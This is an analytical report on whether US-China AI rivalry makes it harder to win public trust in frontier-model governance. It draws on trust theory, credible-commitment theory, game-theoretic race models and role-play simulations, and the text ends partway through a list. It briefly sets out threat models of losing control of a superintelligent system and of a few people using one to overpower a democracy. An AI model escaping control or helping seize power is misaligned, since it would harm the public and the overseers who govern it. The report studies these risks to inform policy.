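# Does AI rivalry between nations make it harder to win public trust in the governance of frontier models?

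## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading ones, and both governments want their own country to lead. Many of these companies have promised to limit the dangers of what they build, and governments ask the public to rely on those promises or on rules that back them up. Critics argue that the rivalry will lead developers and governments that fear falling behind to cut back on safety and lose the public's confidence.

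What counts as a frontier model changes as better models appear, but a law needs a fixed threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Such a threshold can miss a new model that reaches the same ability with less computing.

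An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up AI development for fear that a rival will get ahead. This fear matters more than how close the rivals are, so two countries can race while one is well ahead, or be nearly level without racing. A safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government about how it will limit the risks of AI. Sixteen companies made one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the UK government listed OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. In the extreme case, signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below set thresholds.

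The AI contest between the United States and China is close. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose files anyone can download with the best closed models on public sale. On December 3, 2026, the top downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that an American closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and laboratories may hold better models in private, but three to four months is a fair working figure for the gap between the two countries' public models.

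### The four links

The claim has four steps: rivalry makes caution a greater disadvantage; developers and governments then weaken or break their safety commitments; the public notices and trusts them less; and lower trust makes responsible governance harder. All four must be true for the claim to hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole claim about 41%.

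Rivalry makes caution a greater disadvantage if a competitor can use the months a developer spends on testing to catch up. Evidence that careful developers lose little speed, or win customers by being careful, would count against this link. One anecdote suggests that caution can attract customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But the episode also raises doubt about how much of the pressure comes from rivalry between nations. Within hours of the Defense Department cutting its use of Anthropic's models, OpenAI, another American company, announced a deal covering classified networks. If most of the pressure comes from domestic competitors, it would persist without China.

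It is easier to document that a promise was weakened than to establish why. The company may have found the promise unworkable, or its investors may have lost patience. If an official mentions China afterwards, that doesn't show that China was the cause. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, recounts that the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, then cited R1 as showing that Trump had been right. But a model released that day can hardly have prompted the decision. The second link would look weak if commitments mostly survived when rivals were close, or if companies dropped them just as often when no foreign rival was near.

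For broken promises to reduce trust, the public also has to notice them. Most people may never have heard of the Seoul commitments, and their distrust may have other causes, such as lost jobs or what chatbots say to children. People may also notice a broken promise and forgive it because they want their country to win. The best evidence for this link would be a drop in trust among people who knew of a broken promise, with no similar drop among people who did not.

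Low trust could then obstruct governance if voters refuse to fund a regulator, disbelieve a government that says a model is safe, or reject a treaty because they expect their own side to cheat. Evidence against this would be voters who demand binding laws because they distrust AI companies, and who get those laws.

### Trust, and deserving it

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a company, a government or a rule without checking it themselves. A person can trust one of these and not another. For example, someone may assume that an AI company will say anything to sell its product and still expect the state to restrain it. A new law will do little to reassure someone who trusts neither the company nor the state.

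California's SB 53 tries to shift people's reliance from companies to rules. The think tank Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the state can monitor and enforce. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the governor presented it as a law that "builds public trust". The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. Californians who rely on the law instead of the developer's word must still trust the Attorney General to act. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues more generally in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that measures to stop people from betraying trust themselves depend on trust, because every guarantee is incomplete.

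O'Neill's more important distinction is between being trusted and being trustworthy. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. The poll measured attitudes, not how often doctors or journalists tell the truth. People misplace both trust and distrust. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to find than evidence of trust, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

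If AI companies are breaking their promises, people who stop trusting them are judging correctly, and a campaign to win back that trust would do harm. The aim should be what O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

Polls are also a weak measure of trust because people who say they distrust an industry often go on relying on it. O'Neill therefore prefers to look at what people do when they have a choice. That test works for a chatbot, which anyone can stop using, but not for the governance of frontier models, because nobody can opt out of the risk that a stranger will use a model to attack a hospital's computers. Opinion surveys are then almost the only evidence available, and readers should treat them with caution.

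More oversight does not reliably bring more trust, either. British institutions faced more and more audits and targets over two or three decades, while polls generally reported declining trust in them. O'Neill suggests this was partly because much of the resulting information was no use to non-experts. A long technical safety report could likewise make a developer behave better without giving the public a way to tell.

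### What makes a promise believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the person making it would lose by breaking it or cannot break it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" does little, since the seller knows the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

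Promises work the same way. Schelling points out that nobody would lend to corporations without their legal "right" to be sued, even though that right sounds like a burden.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders make their intentions believable. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they later back down, such as by making a public vow that voters will punish them for breaking. A leader sinks costs by spending resources up front, for example by mobilizing troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as the difference between commitment and signaling. Tying hands changes what the leader will later want to do, whereas sinking costs leaves later choices unchanged and can only reveal what the leader already wanted.

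Take a company that promises to pause: it will stop training any model that its tests show could help someone make a biological weapon, until it has safeguards. One day a test comes back positive. Let G be what the company gains by carrying on regardless, C what it loses if outsiders catch it, and p the chance that they do. The promise is credible if

p × C > G.

If C is 12 and G is 8, in any unit, and outsiders are sure to detect a violation, the company pauses. Anyone who knows the numbers can predict that it will. If a rival is three months behind, the company could lose its lead by pausing, so G rises to 15 and the company carries on. Secrecy has a similar effect. If outsiders catch only half of all violations, the expected loss is 6, which is less than the original G of 8, so the promise fails even without the rival.

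Rivalry may also reduce C, because customers and voters who believe their country must win may excuse a company that breaks its word to stay ahead. Patell and Guest (2026) raise a similar doubt about governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They are unsure that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

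Sinking costs does less to make the promised pause credible. The company could build a large testing laboratory before the promise applies, but the money is gone whether it pauses or not, so the comparison between G and p × C stays the same. The spending is informative only if a company that meant to carry on would have refused to pay for the laboratory. This is the logic of a costly signal, an action that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too costly. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sets out this logic for states. Patell and Guest doubt that it works when the prize is very large. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from looking restrained, so it will send the signal too. A developer that plans to race later likewise gains from an early reputation for care. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats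 this as a question of "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

Quek also added two kinds of signal, installment costs and reducible costs, to Fearon's pair. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI and gives examples of each. The last column below shows how all four apply to the pause.

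| Signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples in AI | For a promise to pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking the promise | Public commitments to test models | Announce the rule publicly and accept a fine for breaking it |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Investment in testing facilities | Build the testing laboratory now |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Sustained verification; tools that account for chips in data centers | Pay outside inspectors every year |
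| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can win some back | Investment in more interpretable models | Deposit money that the company forfeits if it carries on |

Verification, meaning ways for one side to check that another is keeping an agreement, raises p. It is probably the most useful item in the table, since a fine has little effect if nobody can see inside the data center. Schelling noticed the same problem in ordinary bargains, where the usual answer was to base the deal on something visible, even when the parties cared about something else. A pause, for example, could be based on the number of chips running instead of the company's own judgment of danger.

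Vague wording also weakens a commitment. Schelling, writing about threats, advised leaving as little room for discretion as possible, because the other side can see the loopholes too. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, which leaves them considerable discretion. A competitor-contingent commitment, a safety promise that binds only if rivals meet a similar standard, leaves even more. Anthropic's revised pause pledge is similar, since it lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such promises are easier to keep because they apply mainly when keeping them requires little sacrifice, but for the same reason they reassure people least when a rival is close.

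All of this gets harder over time. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today becomes trivial once AI has made the party facing it far richer or stronger. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the people who made the promise leave or change their minds. They write about states, but both problems also apply to a company that expects its next model to be worth many times its last.

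### Four views of the rivalry

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios. On this first view, rivalry reduces safety and then trust, and the remedy is cooperation between countries.

Others think the danger lies in losing the AI race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. Supporters of this view add that a lead gives careful developers time to make their models safe and earn the public's trust.

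Transformer argues that the race is largely a story that serves domestic interests. It says American companies tell this story to win contracts and fend off regulation, while China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy. If so, the damage to trust comes less from China's progress than from how people in Washington and Silicon Valley use it.

A fourth view is that distrust can help, because people who no longer believe promises ask for binding rules instead. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, came close to this view when he told Axios that alarm over chatbots' effects on children has created a "Bernie to Bannon" coalition that could bring in compulsory testing.

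## Game-theory models of safety in a race

The claim starts from the idea that rivalry increases the disadvantages of caution. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when that would be true. A modeler writes down what each player wants and knows, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

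### A lead and a rival's hostility

Later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

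Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking by a hair gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI turns out well. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), because the leader's AI turns out well with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e. The laggard is content to stay behind when

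s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff, whether it overtakes or stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
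| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so hostility alone raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%. Some people worry that US-China hostility could have this effect.

But the formula equally supports building a large lead. Safety is the ratio of lead to enmity, so doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.4 gives the same safety as a lead of 0.2 at enmity 0.5. A policy that raises both may leave safety unchanged. If export controls double a lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.25.

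The formula doesn't depend on the leader's character, so a large Chinese lead would be as safe as a large American one. The model therefore supports a large lead for any developer, careful or not. It also assumes that the leader will use its whole lead for safety, when a real leader might use it to get further ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the laggard's, which is how much it would suffer if the leader won. The leader could therefore make itself safer by convincing its rival that defeat would be bearable, for instance by promising to share the benefits. The rival would have to believe that promise, and Patell and Guest's doubts about American promises of restraint apply here too.

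The paper also covers races with more teams and with different levels of knowledge. The table below applies its formulas to a race with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
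| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best team is likely to have a smaller margin over the next. The teams' nationality doesn't matter here, since three more American companies near the front would shrink the leader's margin as much as three Chinese ones. This gives some support to the view that commercial competition does more damage than competition from China. However, companies in one country may be less hostile to each other than two governments are.

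The finding about information surprised the authors. A team that knows it is neck and neck has much more reason to think a small cut in safety will decide the race than a team that knows nothing about its position. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams also slightly reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters most, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

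Information is also less dangerous if luck plays a larger part in who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. If a small lead only slightly improves the odds, rivals who learn they are close gain less by cutting safety, while those who learn they are far apart still feel less pressure to cut it. Full knowledge can then be safer than knowing only one's own strength.

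Public rankings put today's developers closest to the last row of the table. A government can learn whether a rival is keeping a safety agreement without learning how capable the rival's best model is, so this doesn't count against verification. In practice this is difficult, because an inspector who can check compliance may also see how capable the model is.

### Rivals that can wait

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, but a real government can hold back a dangerous system until its engineers understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds this option. Two states compete for the advantage of being first to make a new technology work. Their knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. More powerful versions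 are more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk.

In this model, a large lead can be safer or more dangerous than a small one, depending on the laggard. If the laggard is weak, or would not mind losing very much, it waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. If it is capable and badly wants to avoid losing, it has a reason to gamble before the leader masters the technology, and the danger falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners far behind give up and runners level with each other stick to the course, but a runner slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win.

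The two countries' public models are three or four months apart, so China looks more like the capable laggard than the distant one. If enmity is also high, a modest American lead may make the race more dangerous. Whether enmity is high enough is a matter of judgment, since nobody has measured it on the game-theory model's scale. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, as in the earlier paper, more enmity never makes the race safer.

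Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a disaster risk of just over 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both use a weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. If research cuts the risk to just under 17%, both states deploy their most powerful version at once. Each attempt is safer, but the overall risk of disaster rises. Each further improvement reduces the total danger only when the technology is already fairly safe.

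Rivals might also avoid a race by trading technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leading are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

*To regulate or not* (2019), an early model from the group around the computer scientist The Anh Han, is about whether a government should impose safety rules on its own developers. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned higher payoffs instead of calculating the best one. Developers must complete a number of steps to reach supremacy in some field. Safe developers bear a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and move faster but risk a setback.

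In a simplified race between two developers, a safety rule would help both if an unsafe developer's probability of losing everything, p, is between one-third and two-thirds. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that the cost of precautions hardly matters. Two safe developers each win half the time, so each earns an average of half a prize in the time a safe developer takes to finish. If one becomes unsafe, it always finishes first and earns an average of 1.5 × (1 − p) prizes in the same time, so it gains whenever p is below two-thirds. But if both are unsafe, each earns 0.75 × (1 − p), which is less than half a prize when p is above one-third.

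Between one-third and two-thirds, each developer is tempted to be unsafe even though both would do better if both were safe, so a safety rule helps them. Above two-thirds, a developer has no reason to abandon precautions while its rival keeps them. Below one-third, the rule slows everyone down for too little benefit.

These limits assume that the setback hurts only the unsafe developer. If an unsafe frontier model would also harm the public, a safety rule could be worthwhile even when p is small. The limits also depend on supremacy being close. If it is many steps away, the ordinary costs and earnings of each step matter more.

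### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, both sides also prefer mutual restraint, but each wants to race only if it expects the other to. Diplomatic reassurance can therefore stop a race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

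*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, shows that one game can take either form. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a lower chance, x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

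With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, each country expects a payoff of 6 if both are careful. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which adds 2 to its expected payoff before c is subtracted. In the tables below, the United States' payoff comes first in each pair.

When c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
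| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

When c = 3, it is a trust dilemma:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

In general, accelerating alone is worth g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting the cost of catastrophe. If g is greater than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If g is less than c, they face a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

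Their payoffs also determine how much a country needs to trust its rival. It should be careful if it thinks its rival will be careful with a probability above g/c. With g = 2 and c = 3, it needs to be more than 67% confident. If catastrophe is worse, with c = 20, it needs to be only more than 10% confident. If g is greater than c, being careful isn't justified even if the country is certain that its rival will be careful.

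In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task, would be a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about survival. They derive three dangers from these assumptions. A rival that saw defeat coming would have reason to attack data centers or steal the technology. Losing control of a system that could overpower armies would be disastrous, and the system would probably have to improve so fast that its builders had little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did learn, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower their own democracy, having built it in secret and without public input.

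Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that is more than about 11% confident its rival is doing the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because racing would require enormous data centers that other states could spot. They accept that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or train with much less computing power.

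The argument works best against someone who accepts both of its starting assumptions. Someone who expects AI to strengthen armies gradually will see less reason to race but also less danger in racing. Katzke and Futerman's own example also shows how fragile restraint can be. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It will go ahead if it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

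But that 20% isn't fixed. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and reject it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that accelerates because it doubts its rival may give the rival good reason to accelerate too.

A large enough catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when winning brings a large enough advantage, players race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. Abraham and colleagues' payoffs suggest how this can happen. Once one country accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does. In the example, the other country gets 4 − c by being careful and 6 − c by accelerating, so it accelerates whether c is 1 or 1,000.

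In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) get a different answer because they assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A country that holds back alone can therefore still prevent a disaster if it wins. In their model, each country either pauses, with no risk of disaster, or races, with a 15% risk if it wins. They then ask how bad losing control would have to be before pausing served a country's own interest. They measure this harm relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

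The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries. Their winner-takes-all case means that the loser gets nothing.

| Assumptions | Both race if the cost is below | Trust dilemma if the cost is between | Both pause if the cost is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
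| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

Above the upper limit, a country pauses even if its rival races. Of the models of states described here, this one gives the simplest self-interested reason for unilateral restraint. Milder consequences for the loser make a pause easier, as lower enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

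A lead can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the rivals would otherwise have raced or paused. When the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the penalty for losing control is 2, equal rivals face a trust dilemma. If one of them has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, it pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races and has about a 38% chance of winning. The total risk of disaster is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause.

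Anyone who thinks human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should want to pause under any of these assumptions. Yet no leading country is pausing. Their leaders may put the risk well below 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, or they may care more about an election in two years than a catastrophe in ten. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politics can conflict with a nation's long-term interest.

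"Moratorium" is also a loose name for the careful option. A country that "pauses" in this model can still win the race to superintelligence, just more slowly and with perfect safety. A real moratorium would give up that chance, at least for a time, and some danger would remain. Roussel and colleagues cite the Biden administration's executive order on AI as part of their evidence that governments increasingly see the danger, but President Trump had already revoked it. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

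A few assumptions therefore explain why these models reach different conclusions. A race looks like a prisoner's dilemma if winning is worth much more than coming second, speeding up greatly improves the odds of winning, and catastrophe seems unlikely or bearable. It looks like a trust dilemma if the shared danger outweighs the temptation to race. Unilateral restraint makes sense only if one country's precautions reduce the danger even while the other races. Those precautions might help if the danger comes mainly from whichever system arrives first, but they would help much less if any careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe, even after a careful one had won.

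Restraint also depends on how soon countries expect AGI. Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many periods, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive and each country earns ordinary returns from its AI. In the prisoner's dilemma above, breaking ranks is worth 1 if AGI arrives. When the chance of arrival is 10% per period, mutual caution can last if it earns each country just 0.11 more per period than breaking ranks would. When the chance is 50%, it must earn 1 more. The belief that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder if countries value AGI more than they fear it. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and suggests that these could create conditions for cooperation.

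The public hardly appears in any of these models, but Abraham and colleagues mention one way it could matter. Hasty development might cause minor accidents, and a public backlash might then slow the country that had hurried. In their model, this would raise x, the careful country's chance of winning. If x rose from 0.25 to 0.4 in the example, accelerating alone would be worth 0.8 instead of 2. Because 0.8 is less than the catastrophe cost of 1, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Public distrust could therefore make restraint easier, provided that it slows careless developers more than careful ones and that the public in both countries can slow them.

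### Users who trust or check

Other models include the public as a player. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI developers and regulators together. Regulators are tempted to neglect enforcement because doing it properly takes money and effort. In the model, users who trust AI only when the regulator is effective give regulators a reason to enforce the rules. Developers then build safer systems, and users have good grounds to trust them. This works only if regulation isn't too expensive. A campaign that persuaded users to trust every regulator would remove that incentive.

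That model treats trust as a single decision about whether to use AI. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines trust as checking less often, which is close to what public trust means in this report. In its model, users and developers interact repeatedly. Some users always adopt the product without checking it, some never adopt it, and some check every time and stop using a product that proves unsafe. A fourth group checks until it has seen several safe rounds in a row and then checks only occasionally, while a fifth makes a similar switch after several unsafe rounds. Developers choose between being safe, at some cost, and being unsafe, at the risk of a penalty.

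In the main example, a developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts its product. Safety costs 0.5, the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1, and there are ten rounds. If no users check whether the product is safe, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round and an unsafe one 3.9. If everyone checks and leaves after the first unsafe round, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 per round. A developer earns more by being safe if a little over 11% of users check and the rest adopt without checking, so a minority of users can protect everyone even when the law is weak.

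Each user would rather leave the checking to others. Checking a safe product takes effort and brings no visible benefit, so users tend to check less as developers behave well, and developers then start to gain from being unsafe again. Occasional checking slows this decline. Over ten rounds, a user who checks in the first three and then a quarter of the time makes about 4.75 checks instead of ten.

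The result depends heavily on the cost of a check. When checks cost little, all developers in the simulation became safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, an eighth of what a safe product is worth to the user, users and developers both cycled between good and bad behavior. At a cost of 1, users first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and most users then abandoned the product. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error. At a cost of 1, these users checked often enough to keep most developers behaving safely. At a cost of 2, the system usually collapsed, but 56% of developers stayed safe when the simulated players experimented more.

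Apart from these cycles, the authors find three simple outcomes that can last.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
| --- | --- |
| Developers are unsafe and users stay away | An unsafe product harms the people who use it |
| Developers are unsafe and users adopt anyway | An unsafe product still benefits its users, and the penalty is less than the cost of safety |
| Developers are safe and users adopt | The penalty is greater than the cost of safety |

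The middle row is the most worrying for frontier models. People who find a chatbot useful have little reason to stop using it because of the danger it poses to others, so checking by users can't deter the developer from unsafe behavior, and only the penalty can. Bashir and colleagues model harm to the user but not to anyone else, so their more hopeful results apply better to faulty consumer products than to catastrophic risks.

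Most people also can't check a frontier model themselves and would have to rely on auditors, regulators or journalists. Bashir and colleagues recommend transparency, audits and independent tests, which make checking easier, but only if someone the public has reason to trust can use the results.

Neither model includes a foreign rival. A close rival would raise the cost of safety and, through secrecy, the cost of checking, much as it weakened the promise to pause. A government that wants its companies to win may also hesitate to fine them, which lowers the penalty. Each change moves the model toward unsafe products, and the public may then either stay away or keep using AI it has no good reason to trust. The rivalry would damage trustworthiness in both cases, but a survey might detect the damage only if people stayed away.

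None of these models measures real behavior. Researchers choose the payoffs, and values such as an enmity of 0.5 or a checking cost of 1 are not based on observations. The models can show that a claim about racing follows from certain assumptions, but not that governments, companies or users behave that way. If trust is defined as checking less, researchers could measure it by counting how often people check an AI company's statements, and could test whether people check less when they believe their country is in a race.

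## Experiments with simulated races and with race arguments

Experiments can show how people behave when they face a rival, which the models in the previous section can only assume. In some experiments, researchers put players in a simulated race and observe how they treat safety. In others, they show citizens an argument or a set of policies and record what they prefer. Either kind can show cause and effect only if researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, such as a race or no race.

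### Players in a race

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the future of AI. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or spying on a rival, and divides its research effort between making AI more powerful and making it safer. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine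 did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the game ends badly for everyone.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, from think tanks, universities, training courses, AI companies and student groups. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and at least 39 included some players with expert knowledge. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. These players should have been unusually receptive to arguments for caution.

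Even so, no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments that safety was important, then cut corners as the end approached. Some ignored safety until the last moment, and others tried to get governments to pay for it. In some games, players did pause before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and the facilitators thought this often prevented a catastrophe. Restraint may therefore be easier while that technology is still some way off, which fits Abraham and colleagues' finding that caution is harder to sustain when countries expect AGI soon.

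Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the final technology jointly. In these games, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Cheating was harder when players had worked more on verification, but they rarely prioritized auditing companies. In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader, which is one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count the agreements, the defections or the games in which players cut safety, so readers can't calculate how often each happened.

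The games partly support the view that commercial competition does more damage than China. When research was public, the companies almost always began to race each other, and the facilitators thought company teams generally behaved less responsibly than either government. Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But most players were European or North American, so this is evidence only of how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders would act.

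The rules of the game may also encourage recklessness. Suppose two teams each have an 80% chance of building a safe system. If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 64%. A team that waits until it is certain its own system is safe raises this to 80%, but it alone risks losing the race for a benefit everyone shares. The game ends after deployment, so no voter, customer or court can punish a reckless team, whereas real companies and governments would have to live with the consequences.

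For several reasons, these observations aren't a controlled test of whether rivalry causes recklessness:

- There were no comparison games without a foreign rival, so the same players might have cut corners anyway.
- The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. They wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they themselves expected.
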